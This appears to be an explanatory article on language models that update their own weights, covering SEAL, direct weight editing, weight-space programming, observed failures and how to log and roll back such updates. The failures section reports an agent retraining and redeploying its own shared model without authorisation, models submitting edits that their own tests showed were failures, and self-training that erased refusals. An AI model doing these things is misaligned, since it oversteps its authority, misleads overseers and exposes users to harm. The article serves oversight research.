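# Monitoring, bounding and rolling back weight updates that AI models make to themselves

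## How can a model change its own weights?

A neural network computes by multiplying and adding, and its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers it multiplies by. A large language model has billions of them. During training, a program called an optimiser repeatedly makes small changes to each weight to reduce the network's errors on a large amount of example text. The developer then normally freezes the weights, so every user gets the same ones until the next release.

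In some research systems, a language model chooses the content of an update to its own weights by writing the text it will train on, picking the training settings, or writing new values directly into its weight matrices. Whoever is responsible for such a model needs to know what each self-generated update changed and be able to undo it if it goes wrong. Researchers have proposed several controls, such as logging every change, confining updates to a small add-on, capping their size, testing behaviour before an update takes effect, and keeping an old copy to restore. Where a control can be applied depends on how the update was made.

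### A small example

Inside the network, every token (a word or part of a word) has a *hidden state* at each layer. This is a vector, a list of numbers that the next layer takes as its input. Real hidden states have thousands of entries. Take one with only two, and a single weight matrix $W$ that acts on it:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad h=\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Wh=\begin{pmatrix}5\\5\end{pmatrix}.$$

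An update replaces $W$ with $W' = W + \Delta W$, where $\Delta W$ is the *weight difference*. Suppose that

$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}-0.6&-0.9\\-0.8&-1.2\end{pmatrix},\qquad W'=\begin{pmatrix}1.4&0.1\\0.2&1.8\end{pmatrix},\qquad W'h=\begin{pmatrix}2.9\\2.2\end{pmatrix}.$$

All four weights changed, but the second row of $\Delta W$ is 4/3 times the first. For any hidden state, the update can therefore only move the output back or forth along one line, in the direction $u = (0.6, 0.8)$. The *rank* of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which it can move the output, so this difference has rank one. A diagonal matrix with entries $-0.6$ and $-1.2$ could move the output in any direction in the plane, so it has rank two, the most that a two-by-two matrix can have.

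A *norm* measures the size of the difference, and several are in use. The Frobenius norm is the root of the summed squares, here $\sqrt{3.25} \approx 1.80$. The spectral norm is the most that the matrix can stretch any input of length one. For a rank-one matrix it equals the Frobenius norm, but for the diagonal example it is 1.2 and the Frobenius norm is 1.34. The per-weight norm is the largest single change, 1.2. This update is very large compared with $W$, which has a Frobenius norm of 3.87. That makes the example easy to follow, but most real updates are much smaller relative to the weights.

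The same difference also factors into two thin matrices:

$$\Delta W = BA,\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.8\end{pmatrix},\qquad A=\begin{pmatrix}-1&-1.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

This is the idea behind a *low-rank adapter*, or LoRA. The original matrix stays frozen, and training changes only $B$ and $A$. This doesn't reduce the number of values to train in the toy case, but for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 adapter has 65,536 instead of 16.8 million. The adapter is stored in a separate file that engineers can attach or remove.

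A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of all the weights at one moment. People measure an update against the *reference model*, which is the last approved checkpoint. A *rollback* reloads the reference model, or removes the adapter if the update is stored in one.

### Writing the training data

In SEAL, a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the model writes its own training data, but an optimiser still updates the weights. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the peer-reviewed conference NeurIPS, compares this to a student who learns more from rewritten notes than from the textbook.

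SEAL has an inner loop, which makes one update. The model receives a context $C$, for instance a factual passage, with the instruction to list several implications of the content. Its reply is the *self-edit*, SE. Software then fine-tunes the model on that reply through a LoRA adapter:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \text{SFT}(\theta, \text{SE}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together and SFT for supervised fine-tuning, ordinary training on example text. The updated model then answers questions about the passage without having the passage in front of it.

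An outer loop trains the model to write more useful self-edits. For each passage the model writes several candidates, software makes the update for each one separately, and a candidate earns a reward $r$ if its update improved the answers. The aim is to maximise the expected reward,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(C,\tau)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{SE}}\,[\,r(\text{SE},\tau,\theta)\,],$$

with $\tau$ the set of questions. The reward depends on $\theta$, so a self-edit that helped last week's weights may do nothing for today's, and each round needs fresh samples. The algorithm is simple: discard the self-edits that earned nothing and fine-tune the model to produce the others. Zweiger and colleagues also tried more elaborate reinforcement-learning algorithms and found the training unstable.

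During SEAL's outer-loop training, the published algorithm discards each trial update, whether or not it works. A news report, Kazinform's *How MIT’s new AI framework could rethink machine learning*, instead describes SEAL as keeping an update that works and discarding one that doesn't. The outer loop's lasting effect is a change in how the model writes self-edits, which a log of only the adapters would miss. After this training, a self-edit on a new passage can produce an update that stays.

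For the factual test the researchers used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, and passages from SQuAD, a standard reading-comprehension dataset. The scores are percentages of questions answered correctly without the passage:

| Training text | One passage per update | 200 passages in one update |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage itself | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage plus the untrained model's own implications | 39.7 | 41.0 |
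| Passage plus implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the raw passage had almost no effect. Much of the gain came from having the model write implications, even without the outer loop. The outer loop added another 7.3 points for single passages and 2.8 points for the batch of 200. With it, the model's own data beat data from GPT-4.1, a much larger model, by only 0.7 points for single passages, but by more for the batch.

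In this experiment the model controls only the training text. People chose the passages, the instruction, the adapter and the learning rate, and they supplied the questions that decide the reward. Few documents come with such questions, so Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own while it still has the text in view. That would let SEAL run on any document, but the model would then be grading its own update, which doesn't seem worth it unless someone else keeps a separate test.

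### Training on the question at hand

*Test-time training* updates the weights on the input that the model is about to answer, and usually discards the update afterwards. SEAL's other experiment builds on this method and uses ARC, a collection of visual puzzles. Each puzzle demonstrates a rule with a few solved pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid.

Software makes more solved pairs by rotating, flipping, transposing or resizing the grids in the existing ones, then fine-tunes an adapter on the enlarged set. The adapted model answers the unsolved puzzle, and the software discards the adapter. If the updates for puzzles 1 and 2 are $\Delta W_1$ and $\Delta W_2$, the model answers the first with $W + \Delta W_1$ and the second with $W + \Delta W_2$. It never runs on $W + \Delta W_1 + \Delta W_2$, as it would if it kept its updates.

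A bad update normally spoils only one answer, because the surrounding software discards the adapter afterwards. Nothing in the adapter itself makes it temporary, so the update lasts if an operator saves the file.

In the version of the procedure that SEAL builds on, the model makes no choices. Researchers fix one recipe for all puzzles, and the input determines the content of the update, so the person who writes the prompt arguably has more influence over the weights than the model does. SEAL gives the model some of the choices. For each puzzle, the model writes a self-edit, a short specification that selects from options that people have defined: which transformations to apply, what learning rate to use, how many passes over the data to make, and whether to compute the error on all tokens or only on the answer.

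With Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, 20% of the self-edits led to a correct answer before the outer loop ran, and 72.5% did afterwards. The model solved none of the puzzles when it was only shown the examples in its prompt, with no update. The test was small, with 8 puzzles and 5 self-edits for each, so 72.5% means 29 successes out of 40. Zweiger and colleagues had also selected puzzles that the right hand-made recipe could solve, which is why they report 100% for that recipe.

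Time is one obstacle to doing this outside a laboratory. Training and scoring a single SEAL self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds. Kazinform, citing the technology outlet VentureBeat, reported that editing a model's weights in real time was not yet feasible, and that the proposed alternative was for the model to collect data through the day and update at set intervals. That schedule would make it easier to test updates first. SEAL's results are research demonstrations on open models, and accuracy on earlier passages fell gradually as Zweiger and colleagues applied successive self-edits.

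### Editing the numbers directly

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, asked a model to make itself better at mathematics without an optimiser. They gave it access to its own weights, its graded answers and a Python session. The software blocked gradients (the quantities an optimiser uses to decide which way to adjust each weight), so every new value had to come from code that the model wrote. The preprint, dated 19 November 2026, has not been peer reviewed.

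A session goes like this:

1. The model answers a set of practice problems, usually 256, and receives a report on how it fails: its accuracy, how many answers hit the length limit, how many end in repetition.
2. On each turn it takes one action. It can run code that reads or replaces weight matrices, request its hidden states on texts of its choice, or run a *paired test*, in which the edited and unedited weights answer the same problems with the same random seeds.
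3. It may make 200 code runs and 20 requests to run the network. One request can cover up to 512 answers, so the second limit is looser than it sounds.
4. When the session ends, whatever edit is on disk counts as submitted. Leaving none is how the model withdraws.

During the session the copy that writes the edits keeps its original weights. The edit acts only in the runs that the model requests.

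The software also supplied a helper function that weakens a matrix along one direction:

$$W' = W - \alpha\, u u^{\top} W,$$

where $u$ is a direction of length one and $\alpha$ the fraction to remove. With $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, this formula gives exactly the $\Delta W$ of the small example. The old output $(5, 5)$ measured 7 along $u$ and 1 across it. The new output $(2.9, 2.2)$ measures 3.5 and 1. The edit has halved whatever $W$ writes along $u$ and left the rest alone.

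One session of the 27B model (27 billion weights, from the open Qwen3.5 family) shows how it chooses $u$. In its report, 80.5% of its answers ran out of tokens, while 96% of those that finished were correct, so the main problem was failing to stop in time. The model compared its hidden states on finished and unfinished answers and edited layer 56, a late layer where the two differed clearly, but its test results got worse. It then tried layer 8. It took as $u$ the direction between the average state of 20 finished answers and that of 20 unfinished ones, and removed 5% of it from the two matrices through which the layer writes its output. Results improved in all three paired tests of this edit (in the largest, 14 answers changed from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong), and the model submitted it. On 490 problems that no session had seen, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%. This small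 gain only just passed the significance test that the researchers had fixed beforehand.

Smaller models in the family did much worse with the same tools. Only about one in ten of the 2B model's code runs worked, and it made no edits. The 4B model added random noise to its weights and kept adding edits even after repeated tests showed that the edited version solved nothing, then withdrew them all at the end. The 9B model tested its edits only on problems it already failed, so the tests couldn't reveal any loss of accuracy, and it submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Fan and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of an ability that emerges with scale. Four sizes of one family, with one or two sessions each, are too few to establish that, but the 9B result shows that a self-edit can wipe out a model's accuracy when the only check is a set of test problems the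 model chose itself.

Fan and colleagues then added an outside check. Before the model decides whether to submit its edit, the software tests the edit once on reserved problems that the model cannot read or use during the session. In the first eight sessions under this rule, the 27B model withdrew five times and submitted three edits. Two of the three brought significant gains on the 490 unseen problems, of 4.0 and 6.6 points. The larger gain raised accuracy to 63.8%.

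Each session started again from the base weights, and each submitted edit replaced the one before it. No session built on an earlier improvement, although the paper presents the sequence as a model that keeps getting better. The model gained the 6.6 points by raising one timing parameter by 0.5 in every layer of a certain type, after which fewer answers ran out of tokens. A model can score higher in these sessions by learning to finish its answers, so the result doesn't show whether a model could edit in a skill that it lacks.

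In another task, the 27B model had to repair a copy of itself in which the researchers had overwritten eight rows of one matrix with strong noise. The damaged copy solved nothing. The intact model found the bad matrix by its outsized values and capped them, but it also capped values in 19 healthy matrices. These edits brought accuracy back to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. When Fan and colleagues applied only the change to the damaged matrix, accuracy reached 55.0%. The model's own tests did not reveal that the unnecessary edits had lowered accuracy.

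In direct editing, the model chooses the layer, direction, strength and test problems, and makes the final decision on submission. People decide the goal, the practice problems and the grading, and they can put parts of the network off limits. In Fan and colleagues' work, the software blocked edits to the input embedding (the table that turns tokens into vectors), the final normalisation and the output layer, as well as rescaling a whole matrix by a constant. Nothing stopped the repair session from opening the clean weights on disk, so they had to check the code runs afterwards to establish that it hadn't.

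### Frontier models as editors, and the argument over what they understand

Fan and colleagues were following up a blog post of 2 November 2026 by Takehi, Teoh, Zhang and Khattab of MIT, who named self-editing as future work. In the post, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable released model, edits the weights of other, much smaller networks, a method the MIT group called *weight-space programming*. The post's best-known result concerns Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that tended to loop in its reasoning. Astra changed 131,072 of the model's roughly 800 million weights, and the smaller model's score on MATH-500, a mathematics test, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. According to a Russian news article, *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), the share of answers that hit the length limit fell from 93% to 33.1%, and the same approach brought no significant gain on Gemma 3 270M, a model that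 already hardly looped. The successful session took about 20.3 hours, according to the Russian business outlet Инк.

Strictly speaking these are not self-generated updates, since one model edits another. They matter here because the technique is the same and the editors are stronger, and because several groups took it up within weeks. All of their papers are unreviewed. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, describe an editing step that, for a single matrix, amounts to

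$$W' = \text{round}\big(W + P(W, H)\big),$$

where $P$ is a program that the editor writes after seeing the current weights $W$ and the history $H$ of its observations. The rounding comes from bf16, the 16-bit number format that stores the result, and the next step starts from the rounded weights. In the small example the new weight 1.4 would end up on disk as 1.3984, so the change that the program computes and the change that the model receives differ slightly.

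*WeightCode* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the program that computes a weight edit. When the same program was rerun on independently trained networks, it computed a new edit for each, and the edits worked. Copying one network's edit to another did not reproduce the gain. This suggests that records of an update should include the program's code along with the difference in weights.

Some fairly impressive evidence suggests that models understand something about how to edit weights. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) gave four frontier models examples of a task and asked for an edit that would make a weaker model do the task with no examples in its prompt. In most runs, without being told about the technique, the editors measured how the examples shifted the weaker model's hidden state at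 the last token of the prompt and wrote that shift into the weights. The edited models matched fine-tuning on the same examples, though they did worse when the wording changed.

*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-day check of the original claims by a group at the Alan Turing Institute in London. The group confirmed that Astra can write, in one reply and without tools, a small network that plays the video game Breakout. They then had two models translate the network back into Python, and both translations chose the same move in all 49,189 game states tested, so Astra had, in effect, compiled a program into weights. On handwritten digits, where no short program exists, Astra's networks got 50% right, against 82% for a simple method that compares each image with the average image of each digit. The paper also includes objections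 from others. Matthew Honnibal noted that every language-model experiment in the MIT post relied on Python, and that the Qwen experiment also relied on running the model. Curtis Pyke found that Qwen's gain shrinks sharply under other sampling settings.

In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the complete weights of small image classifiers as text and asked what they did. The model did accurate arithmetic on the first and last layers but filled in the meaning from familiar datasets. After Ahmed reordered one network's output labels, the model still identified which outputs belonged together, but it misinterpreted every class pair it tried to interpret. The results came mostly from single runs, and the study tested neither editing nor Astra. Ahmed warns that a successful edit may have come from search rather than understanding.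 *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that edit weights, makes the same point about experimental design, because an agent that can run the target network without limit may find a working edit by trial and error.

For the language-model edits, the editor seems to use measurements to decide where to look and then test scores to choose the best edit. Hu and colleagues had Astra search three times for an edit that would improve Qwen3.5-0.8B at mathematics. All three searches ended at the same matrix in layer 23, which is hard to attribute to chance. The edits had little else in common, and they improved scores by 29.45, 27.30 and 5.00 points. The 27B model in Fan's sessions worked in much the same way.

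If that is right, we should be wary of judging an edit by the same test that guided the search for it. *What Does Weight-Space Programming Add to Diffusion Editing?* (2026) compared image-model edits that a language model wrote in one go with versions that it rewrote using an automatic score as feedback. Rewriting raised that score but erased the modest gain that Astra's first versions had shown on a stricter measure, which also required the edited subject to appear in the picture. Hu and colleagues saw a clearer case when Astra edited the 9B Qwen model. Its best candidate gained 29.69 points on the mathematics problems used during the search but lost 0.35 points on MATH-500. Astra discarded that edit and kept the original weights, as it did in 6 of the 16 searches.

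## What has gone wrong when models updated themselves?

In experiments, models that updated themselves have forgotten what they learned earlier, answered harmful requests they used to refuse, and destroyed their own accuracy. One model retrained itself although nobody had asked it to. The damage was usually a side effect of an update meant to improve something else, and none of it required hostile training data.

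### Forgetting earlier updates

Training a network on new material can damage what it learned before, because old and new knowledge share the same weights. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. It matters mainly when updates are meant to be kept rather than discarded after each use.

Zweiger and colleagues tested SEAL for forgetting by updating the model on eight passages in a row, with each update building on the last. After every update, they retested the model on questions about all the earlier passages. Accuracy on those passages fell gradually as updates accumulated, though it never collapsed completely. SEAL's reward did not discourage this forgetting, because it scored each self-edit only on questions about its own passage. Zweiger and colleagues suggest penalising losses on earlier tasks, so later versions might forget less.

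A gradual decline is awkward to catch. The average scores in this test have standard errors (a measure of chance variation) of roughly 2 to 4 percentage points. Take 3 points as typical, and suppose that every new update costs 2 points on the first passage, a figure invented for this example. If the errors are independent, the difference between two scores has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{3^2+3^2}\approx 4.2 \text{ points},$$

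so nobody would notice a drop of 2. After seven more updates the total drop is 14 points, more than three standard errors. A check that compares each version with the one just before it would probably pass most or all of the seven updates. A check against a fixed reference model, here the version saved after the first passage, would show the loss.

### Losing refusals through self-training

The SEAL test covered only questions about the passages, so it doesn't show whether the updates changed anything else. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety of openly available models before and after self-training. Most of its numbers concern Absolute Zero, a method that uses no outside training data. One model both invents coding tasks and solves them, and software checks the answers by running the code. The model earns rewards for correct solutions and for proposing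 tasks that it can learn from.

The researchers sent harmful requests to four of these models, and automatic judges marked the answers. The first three columns below show the percentage of answers that the judge considered safe, and the last column shows the percentage of requests for malicious code that the model refused.

| Starting model | HarmBench (400 requests) | HEx-PHI (300) | SALAD-Bench (about 21,300) | RedCode-Gen (160) |
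|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 base, 7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5 base, 14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 7B | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 14B | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

Safety fell in all fourteen comparisons. Some of the drops could be chance if taken alone, such as the 7B base model's fall of 4.5 points on HarmBench, where a safe rate of 64% on 400 requests has a standard error of 2.4 points. But SALAD-Bench has many more requests, so its standard error is only about 0.3 points, and every model lost between 5.7 and 9.4 points on it. The largest change was in responses to requests for malicious code. The 7B Coder model refused 50 of the 160 requests before self-training and 1 afterwards, perhaps because it had spent that whole training solving every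 coding task it was given.

Before any self-training, these models gave unsafe answers to about a third of the HarmBench requests, so we can't infer from the results how much safety a well-guarded commercial model would lose. But a 70B Llama model that had gone through assistant training also became less safe after further training with AgentGen, a method that generates its own environments and planning tasks.

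Shao and colleagues then ran Absolute Zero themselves on two 7B models for 200 training steps and measured safety every 10 steps. Safety trended downwards over the run. The decline looks gradual, which would leave no single bad step for an auditor to find and remove.

Something similar happened with SEAgent, an agent that operates a desktop computer and chooses its training tasks based on its recent failures. On a benchmark of risky computer tasks, it completed the unsafe action in 39.5% of cases before self-training and 55.3% afterwards. The rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4% for phishing websites but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% for CAPTCHA tasks. The categories seem to be small (18.2% would be 2 of 11 cases), so the overall rate is more reliable. In one example, a user wanted to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to scare people on social media. The original agent refused, but the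 self-trained one opened an image editor and started the task.

According to Shao and colleagues, safety fell even when the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly unsafe. This differs from *emergent misalignment*, where researchers deliberately fine-tune a model on insecure code and it starts to misbehave in unrelated areas. An auditor who searched all of the training data for harmful text could therefore have found none.

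Shao and colleagues suggest that the refusals disappear because safety training is shallow and wears off easily, and because repeated rewards for finishing tasks teach a model to finish whatever it is given. Both explanations seem plausible, but they offer them as hypotheses. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effect of *self*-training from the effect of more training of any kind. That distinction may not matter much to someone deciding whether to accept an update, since the refusals are gone either way.

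A short round of safety training after self-training did not fully repair the damage. It raised the 7B base model from 59.5% to 62.75% on HarmBench, compared with 64.0% originally.

The same paper reports a more dramatic fall in refusals, from 99.4% to 54.4%, in a coding agent whose weights never changed. The agent, SE-Agent (a different system from SEAgent), ran on a model with 480 billion weights. It wrote down strategies from its earlier tasks and received those notes in its prompt when it faced new ones. With no change to the weights, a log of weight differences would be empty and restoring a checkpoint would not reverse the fall. Adding an instruction to treat the notes only as reference raised refusals to 66.9%.

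### Losing refusals for a single answer

Temporary updates can also weaken refusals. In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) tried the simplest version of test-time training, in which a model trains only on the user's prompt before answering it. The prompts were plain harmful requests.

The test used 50 requests, with ten answers to each. A request counted as a failure if at least one of the ten answers was harmful. Averaged over the models, the failure rate rose from 4% to 17% when the update went into a LoRA adapter.

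The chance that any one answer is harmful is much lower than that. If every answer had the same chance $p$ of being harmful, the failure rate would be

$$1-(1-p)^{10},$$

which gives 4% for $p \approx 0.4\%$ and 17% for $p \approx 1.8\%$. In practice the risk probably clusters on certain requests, so these values of $p$ are only a rough guide.

The average covers large differences between models. The rate rose from 2% to 38% for Qwen2.5 7B (from 1 of the 50 requests to 19), from 2% to 24% for Llama 3 8B, and from 10% to 18% for Gemma 7B. The largest models barely changed. Llama 3 70B rose from 4% to 8% at most, and Qwen3 32B never exceeded its starting rate of 2%. This is encouraging, but Antonelli and colleagues adapted the training settings for these two models from smaller ones and think dedicated tuning might have produced a stronger effect.

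More training didn't reliably do more harm. Qwen3 8B's rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 16% after one training step but was back at 2% after five. This may be partly because a model trained too hard on a single prompt starts to produce nonsense. Antonelli and colleagues counted nonsense as safe because it helps nobody do harm. They found that without this correction, standard automatic judges could overstate the rate of harmful answers by up to 13 points. A low rate can therefore also come from a model that has stopped working properly.

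With hostile training data the failure rates were far higher, in the largest models as well.

The software discards each of these updates after one answer, so the damage doesn't accumulate, but the user has already received the harmful answer.

### Retraining that nobody requested

In the experiments so far, people set up the training. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026 by the AI security lab Irregular, describes an agent that started the training on its own.

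Irregular gave one open model two jobs. One copy powered an application, and another powered a coding agent that maintained the application. Both copies loaded from the same checkpoint. The application translated plain English into kelp, a query language that Irregular had made up. For example, a request to subtract 1.09 from a table's ratings and store the result in a new column should produce

`kelp.alter(table='rows').derive(rating_new=rating - 1.09)`

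The application got 0% of the test queries right at the start, as you would expect for a language that exists nowhere else.

Irregular told the coding agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle those queries correctly. The instruction did not mention training, weights or deployment, but the agent had access to the application's code and tests, the model's weights, training tools and the means to deploy a new model. It traced the incorrect outputs to the model it shared with the application, fine-tuned that model and deployed the new version. That version then powered both the application and all future runs of the agent.

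The agent was repairing an application, and the part it chose to repair was also the model it ran on. It didn't need a goal of changing itself for this to happen.

Irregular found that agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to training tools and weights, and less likely when there was a clear fix in the application itself. More capable models proposed it even when neither the task nor the code contained any hint of training. They were less reliable at completing the whole update. Because Irregular built this system so that retraining was possible and the application was bound to fail, the experiment shows that this behaviour can occur but gives little idea of how often it would occur in a company's own systems.

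The retraining also had side effects. Irregular showed that an updated model could absorb sensitive information during training and reproduce it later without access to the original source. File permissions no longer protect information once it is in the weights. Irregular also showed that an agent's retraining could remove a refusal the model had learned. Both changes affected every service and coding agent that ran on the shared model, including those unrelated to kelp. Irregular points out that training a model and deploying it can each be legitimate work for an engineer, but nobody authorised the lasting change that the two produce together.

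### Edits that destroy accuracy

Direct editing has produced the most complete failure so far. The 9B model that Fan and colleagues tested cut its own accuracy from 47.5% to 0% on 200 unseen mathematics problems. It had run 18 tests of its own before submitting the edit, but Fan and colleagues report that it did not act on the results.

The clearest cases of this come from the task of repairing a damaged copy. The 4B model ran 12 tests and the 9B model ran 17, and both submitted repairs that had solved nothing in those tests. This did no further harm, since the damaged copies were already at 0%, but it suggests that giving a model a good test isn't enough and that something outside the model has to be able to reject the edit. The evidence is thin, with only one session per task for each of these sizes. The Rio Times also reported in *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) that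 it had found no independent replication by 26 November.

### Loud and quiet failures

The 9B model's edit was a *loud* failure, meaning that any fair test of accuracy would reveal it. Suppose a tester picks ten problems at random. An undamaged model with an accuracy of 47.5% would get all ten wrong with probability

$$0.525^{10}\approx 0.0016,$$

or about one time in 600. Ten wrong answers are therefore strong evidence that the update broke something, and such a test costs almost nothing.

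In a *quiet* failure, accuracy on the tested tasks stays the same or even improves. The loss of refusals in the Absolute Zero models was quiet because a test of coding ability doesn't measure refusals. The side effects of Irregular's retraining were also quiet. A model could improve clearly on a test of kelp queries even if it had also learned someone's secrets.

Catching a quiet failure takes a test aimed at it, and often a large one. To detect a fall in safe answers from 64.0% to 59.5%, the HarmBench result for the 7B base model, a tester who draws separate random requests for the old and new versions needs roughly

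$$n \approx 7.84\times\frac{0.640\times0.360+0.595\times0.405}{(0.640-0.595)^2}\approx 1{,}800$$

requests for each. The factor 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the fall and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Giving both versions the same requests would normally reduce the number needed, but HarmBench has only 400, and a tester would have to repeat the exercise for every kind of behaviour that matters.

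Zweiger and colleagues noticed forgetting because they kept asking about the old passages. A test on only the newest passage would have missed it. The loss of refusals under test-time training is also easy to miss, and each update exists for only one answer, which leaves little time to test it.

Of these failures, absorbing secrets is probably the hardest to test for. A tester can download standard collections of harmful requests, but none exists for the passwords and customer records that a particular update might have picked up, so the tester has to know what was in the training data to search for them.

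## What should be recorded about each update?

A useful log records both the cause of each update (what the model trained on) and its effect (the resulting weights). A tester needs the training record to search the model for secrets it may have absorbed, and the weights to measure how much they have changed since the model was last approved.

The cause is whatever went into the update: the self-edit or program, the data, the settings, the random seed, and the person or process that asked for it. The effect is the weight difference, along with a short fingerprint of the weights before and after. For two of the updates described earlier, the entries might look like this:

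| | SEAL update on one passage | The 27B model's edit of its layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Who or what started the update, and on what instruction | The same |
| Content | The passage and the self-edit | The program and the direction $u$ that it weakens |
| Settings | Learning rate, passes over the text, adapter rank, seed | The two matrices to change, $\alpha = 0.05$ |
| Difference | The adapter's matrices $B$ and $A$ | The change to the two matrices |
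| Fingerprints | Weights before and after | Weights before and after |

### What the cause and the effect can show

Recording what caused each update helps auditors determine who or what initiated it. Irregular's coding agent retrained its own model after an instruction that mentioned only incorrect outputs. If the log held only the training job and the account that ran it, this would look like ordinary engineering. If it also included the instruction and the agent's actions, an auditor could see that no person had asked for training. If a document later turns out to contain passwords, an engineer can also use the record to find every update that used it.

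However, people can read what caused an update and still miss its side effects. In one of Fan and colleagues' sessions, the 4B model wrote that its random changes to the attention weights, which control how it draws on earlier tokens, should make its attention more conservative. The code was easy to follow, but nothing in it showed that the edit would break the model. Reading the training data wouldn't have revealed that Shao and colleagues' models would refuse less often, either.

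*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026), a mostly conceptual paper about self-modifying agents, gives a reason for this. People can read, compare and revert a text file in which an agent describes itself, but they can observe very little about a change to its weights. A weight change also alters whatever interprets the instructions in that file. The lasting effect of a SEAL self-edit is a weight change, though the self-edit is easy to mistake for the readable kind because it is written as text.

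If the weight differences from each update are recorded, an engineer can add them up to measure the total movement since the reference model, or use a stored difference to get the old weights back (what this does and doesn't restore is a separate question). The differences are much weaker evidence of where a change came from. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes how someone can replace training examples with others and still get almost identical updates.

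The weights carry some trace of the data. *WARP*, a method that estimates a model's mix of training domains from its weights before and after fine-tuning, achieved average errors as low as 5 percentage points per domain on BERT and 10 on GPT-2, two small older models. That could expose a log that lists mathematics as the training data when the model trained mostly on something else. It would miss a few pages of customer records, because they would change the estimated mix by less than the method's error.

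Neither record covers an agent's prompts and saved notes, which need entries of their own because they can weaken refusals too.

### How much space the log needs

Storing the cause is cheap, because a self-edit is at most a few pages of text. The cost of storing the effect depends on the form of the update:

| What the log stores | Numbers | Size at two bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| Full difference for a 27-billion-weight model | 27 billion | 54 GB |
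| Full difference for one 5,000 by 5,000 matrix | 25 million | 50 MB |
| Rank-16 adapter on that matrix | 160,000 | 320 KB |
| Direction $u$ for a rank-one edit of that matrix | 5,000 | 10 KB |

The adapter has $16 \times (5{,}000 + 5{,}000)$ parameters, since $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows. Saving one full difference per hour for a 27B model would take about 39 TB in a 30-day month. A large company could afford that much storage, but it would be inconvenient for most others.

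The rank-one edit, $W' = W - \alpha uu^{\top}W$, takes everything except $u$ and $\alpha$ from the old weights, so the log needs only a few lines of code and one vector. But the entry is useless without the checkpoint the edit started from. The 27B model computed $u$ from hidden states on 40 of its own answers, and Fan and colleagues found that the same weights with the same seeds don't reproduce answers exactly. The log therefore has to include $u$ itself, because generating the answers again would give a slightly different vector.

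Rounding causes another discrepancy. Adjacent values in the 16-bit format are roughly 0.4% to 0.8% apart, so a weight that the formula changes by 0.1% rounds back to its old value. The 27B model's edit changed its two matrices by 0.6% and 0.1% of their norms, so many weights in the second probably did not change. The log should therefore record a fingerprint of the weights as saved.

If an edit changes only some of the weights, the log can store just those. Astra's edit of Qwen3.5-0.8B changed 131,072 weights. Storing a four-byte position and a two-byte new value for each one takes 0.79 MB, compared with 1.6 GB for the whole model.

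RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes software for reinforcement learning on large models that saves space in a similar way. In one mode, it sends only the changed bytes from the machines that train the model to those that run it. It can encode the changes in two ways. *Overwrite* stores each changed position with its new value. *XOR* stores a 1 wherever the old and new bits differ, so a change from 1010 to 1001 is stored as 0011. Applying this difference to the old bits gives the new ones, and applying it again restores the old ones.

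RadixArk treats that last property as a hazard, because accidentally applying the file twice silently restores the old weights. The property is useful in a log, because the same file can redo or undo an update. An overwrite file can't undo an update by itself, because it doesn't contain the old values. Recording changes by ordinary subtraction is also slightly risky at 16 bits, because the difference between two weights sometimes needs more digits than the format has.

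### Why the same recipe gives different weights

If rerunning an update always gave the same result, the cause would be enough and nobody would need to store the difference. In practice, training often doesn't replay exactly. One reason is that computers round after every addition. Take a machine that keeps three significant digits:

$$(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100, \qquad 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101.$$

A log should also record the hardware and software versions, because the same update can give different results on different machines. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum across thousands of parallel units, and the order in which it combines the pieces depends on the hardware and affects rounding. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists several other causes. Chips differ in whether they round once or twice when they multiply and then add, and in whether they treat extremely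 small numbers as zero. They also draw different random numbers from the same seed. Many frameworks have a "deterministic mode", but it only guarantees the same result on the same machine.

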